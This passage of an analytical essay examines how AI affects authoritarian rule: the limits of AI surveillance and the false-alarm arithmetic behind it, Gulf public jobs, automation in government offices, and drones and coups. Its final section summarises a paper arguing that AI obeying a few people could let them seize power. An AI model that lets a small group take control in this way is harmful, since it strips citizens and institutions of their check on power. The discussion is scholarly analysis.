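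A government can import these tools without having its own AI industry. In a follow-up study on exports, Beraja and his co-authors found that autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to buy facial recognition from China, particularly when they faced unrest. An oil state can therefore buy surveillance with its oil income before it earns anything from AI.

Events since 2020 have also shown the limits of surveillance. In November 2022, crowds in several Chinese cities protested against the covid lockdowns, many of them holding up blank sheets of paper. China's police had more AI by then than at the end of the period covered by Beraja and colleagues' data, but it did not stop the protests from spreading. The government dropped the most important restrictions within weeks, though it also detained or pressured some of the protesters. People got the policy change they wanted most,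 but they gained no more say in later decisions.

After the 2022 protests, Iran installed AI cameras to catch women who broke its dress code, but many women kept defying the code. In January 2026, millions of people demonstrated across all 31 provinces. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) write in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* that the government survived by using live ammunition and foreign Shia militias, and that more than 30,000 people may have died. Even with oil revenue and modern surveillance, the government depended on men who were willing to shoot, some of them from abroad, as in Bahrain.

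### False alarms and frightened citizens

Anastasopoulos and Lian think that better AI will not solve the underlying problem, because of what they call the autocrat's calibration dilemma. A system that predicts who is dangerous needs a threshold for raising an alarm. If the government sets the threshold low, the system will flag many harmless people, and their treatment may turn them and their families against the government. If the government sets it high, real opponents will escape notice.

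The dilemma is severe because active opponents are rare. Suppose a system classifies 99 per cent of people correctly and scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats. It will probably find all ten, but it will also flag about 10,000 harmless people, so only about one flagged person in a thousand is a threat. A single scan of China's 1.4 billion people would flag about 14 million. If staff spent half an hour checking each case, the work would take about 3,900 people a full year. China could manage that once a year, but daily scans would require about 1.4 million full-time staff.

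Better AI could reduce this burden in two ways. It could provide a second test, which would cut the 10,000 false alarms in the smaller example to about 100 if it was equally accurate and its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first. However, the mistakes are rarely unrelated when both tests rely on the same records. AI systems could also read the files in place of analysts.

Those records may also be poor. People who know the government is watching use coded language, leave their phones at home and pretend to be loyal. Local officials hide unrest when their superiors want calm, and exaggerate threats when their superiors want vigilance. In 2022, officials in Henan province reportedly switched the covid health codes of bank customers to red to stop them from travelling to a protest about their frozen savings. A central government that relied on those codes would have had false information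 about both health and discontent.

This argument is strongest against the idea that a government could predict dissent across a whole population, and much weaker where the police already know whom they want. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI can identify known people and help analysts decide which leads to follow. Moscow's metro cameras, for example, helped police find Nikolay Glukhin after he demonstrated alone in 2019. Most opposition movements have leaders the police can name, and arresting those leaders may be enough to stop a movement from growing.

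The calibration dilemma also assumes that mistakes endanger the ruler. Angry citizens are dangerous to him if they might strike, revolt or persuade soldiers to change sides. If he no longer needed their work and could rely on machines for force, he could detain 10,000 harmless people to catch ten opponents and have little to fear from the anger this caused. So although the dilemma is a good reason to doubt that today's surveillance can replace soldiers, it gives little reason to expect that a ruler who had already replaced them would be weak.

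### Public jobs in the Gulf

Officials can also limit a ruler, though less dramatically than soldiers, by delaying orders, leaking them or applying them loosely. If all the clerks stayed at home, the government would soon be unable to pay its police. But Gulf governments also use public jobs to share out oil revenue. About four in five employed Kuwaitis hold public jobs, and Vittori describes overstaffed and inefficient agencies that exist partly to absorb the labour force.

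Such jobs also give the government a way to punish people. After the uprising of 2011, Bahraini employers fired thousands of workers, nearly all of them from state or partly state-owned organisations. Applicants for sensitive government posts need a police certificate confirming that they have never been arrested, even for political reasons. A young Bahraini who joins a march may therefore lose her best chance of a career.

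Public employees have some leverage where the state needs their work. Kuwaiti oil workers did much more damage by striking in April 2016 than clerks in an overstaffed ministry could. Their strike initially cut the country's oil output by more than half, although it ended after three days.

If a Gulf government employs people mainly to share out oil money, AI that does their work gives it no strong reason to dismiss them. It could go on paying them, and most would be no poorer. But the minority whose work the government needs, such as engineers, tax inspectors and the staff who run the payment systems, would lose their leverage, and citizens would lose one of their few remaining ways of putting pressure on the state.

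### AI in government offices

Governments have announced extensive automation. Abu Dhabi plans to spend 13 billion dirhams, about $3.5 billion, to automate every government process and become what it calls the first "AI-native" government by 2027. It expects the plan to create more than 5,000 jobs and remove none. In September 2025, Albania's prime minister appointed an AI system as minister responsible for public contracts, to prevent corruption in them. Three months later, the heads of the agency that developed it were under house arrest, suspected by prosecutors of rigging tenders. They had not been convicted, but the case illustrates that officials still choose, build and supervise such systems.

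Measured savings are smaller and less certain. In late 2024 the British government gave 20,000 civil servants an AI assistant for three months, and they reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. That is roughly 6 per cent of a working day, which across about 550,000 civil servants would equal more than 30,000 jobs. But the participants estimated the savings themselves, and saving half an hour a day in each of sixteen jobs does not make any of them unnecessary. The Department for Business and Trade evaluated its own trial of the same assistant and found no good evidence that the time saved had made staff more productive.

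The largest measured cut happened in the United States, where about 317,000 people left the federal government in 2025 and about 68,000 joined it, shrinking the workforce by roughly a tenth. These departures are not evidence that AI replaced workers. Most of those who left retired or accepted offers to resign, and the administration had decided on the cuts for political and budgetary reasons before AI could do most of the work of those who left. Agencies introduced chatbots in the same months, so some remaining staff may be using AI to cover for missing colleagues.

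In *AI adoption in bureaucracies*, Pieroni and Rossello Roig (2026) use federal agencies' employment records from 2019 to 2024 and report associations between staffing patterns and how exposed an agency's jobs are to AI. Exposure measures how much of a job AI could do or help with, not whether the agency uses AI. The records end before the 2025 cuts.

Proof News' *Can AI Replace Cops' Work?* reports that the head of Axon, the leading American maker of police body cameras, told investors that understaffed departments were moving money from hiring officers to buying technology. The claim needs caution because Axon sells that technology to police. The departments it described were also already having trouble finding recruits, so AI would be filling vacancies. That is a milder change than dismissing officers, although the number of officers might end up the same.

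Counting staff can also miss a loss of independence among those who remain. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six AI systems used for surveillance, policing and military targeting in the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia. It finds some of the same problems in democracies and autocracies, including users who did not follow the rules for checking a system's output. One of the six is Lavender, which the Israeli army used to mark suspected militants in Gaza. Intelligence officers told the Israeli magazine +972 in 2024 that they sometimes spent only about 20 seconds on a target before approving a strike.

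An official who approves whatever an AI system recommends still has a salary and the formal power to refuse, but in practice she provides little more protection than a machine would. This kind of replacement could become extensive in a democracy without appearing in employment figures.

### Coups and physical force

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) takes the argument about replacement furthest. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers and officials, and obeyed only a few people, those few could seize or keep power without the cooperation of many others. Davidson and his co-authors think this could endanger established democracies as well as autocracies.

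Their argument is about AI that can replace most human staff, and nobody has yet taken power in this way. It fills a gap in the theory of oil states, which usually treats the army as either loyal or disloyal. An automated force would obey whoever controlled it, who might not be the ruler. Officers, engineers or a company with the right access might turn it against him, so the guardianship dilemma would continue among a much smaller group. Ordinary citizens would gain little from that, because no one in the group would be likely to have family among the protesters.

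The war in Ukraine is the best guide to how much machines can do in combat. Drones have caused most of the recent casualties on both sides, and some can follow a target on their own in the last seconds of an attack, after jamming has cut off the pilot. In July 2025 a Ukrainian brigade reported that it had captured Russian soldiers using only drones and ground robots, but people steered the machines remotely, and others had to arm, transport and repair them. Ukraine has perhaps the strongest reason of any country to replace soldiers with machines, but it had done so only in particular tasks, and it had about 880,000 people under arms at the start of 2025.

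Controlling a city differs from fighting a war because police have to search homes, guard prisoners and pick out the people they want to arrest. Robots now accompany police patrols in a few Chinese cities, but mostly as mobile cameras and loudspeakers. Even Xinjiang, where China has built its most intensive surveillance system, advertised more than 90,000 police and security jobs over about a year in 2016 and 2017. The surveillance had created more work for police, who had to staff checkpoints and visit the people the system flagged.

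Killing people takes fewer staff than governing them. A few hundred drone operators might be able to do what once took several battalions, without having to stand in front of the people they were attacking. A ruler who lived on AI rents would also have less reason to avoid a massacre, because he would depend less on his citizens going back to work. Even a fairly crude automated force could therefore be more dangerous under him than under a ruler who depended on wages and taxes.

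The ruler would still need people to make chips, maintain drones and keep the electricity on. Unlike soldiers, most of them would have no chance to refuse a particular order, because a mechanic who services a drone does not know where it will later be sent. Their leverage would be more like that of oil workers, who can stop the whole operation but only by acting together. Foreign suppliers might have more leverage. The United States provides nearly all of Bahrain's weapons, and Vittori argues that it could use this to press for reform, though it has rarely been willing to. An AI company could also set limits on military use, as Anthropic did, if its customer had no other supplier.

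AI has therefore replaced people most in surveillance. Software already does work that would take more watchers than any government could employ, and there is some evidence that fewer new police officers are hired where it is used. In government offices, AI has taken over tasks but has not yet clearly replaced many officials, and the bigger change may be that officials use less of their own judgment. Rulers still depend mainly on people to use physical force against the public, and those people can still defect, though surveillance may stop some movements before soldiers have to choose whether to obey.
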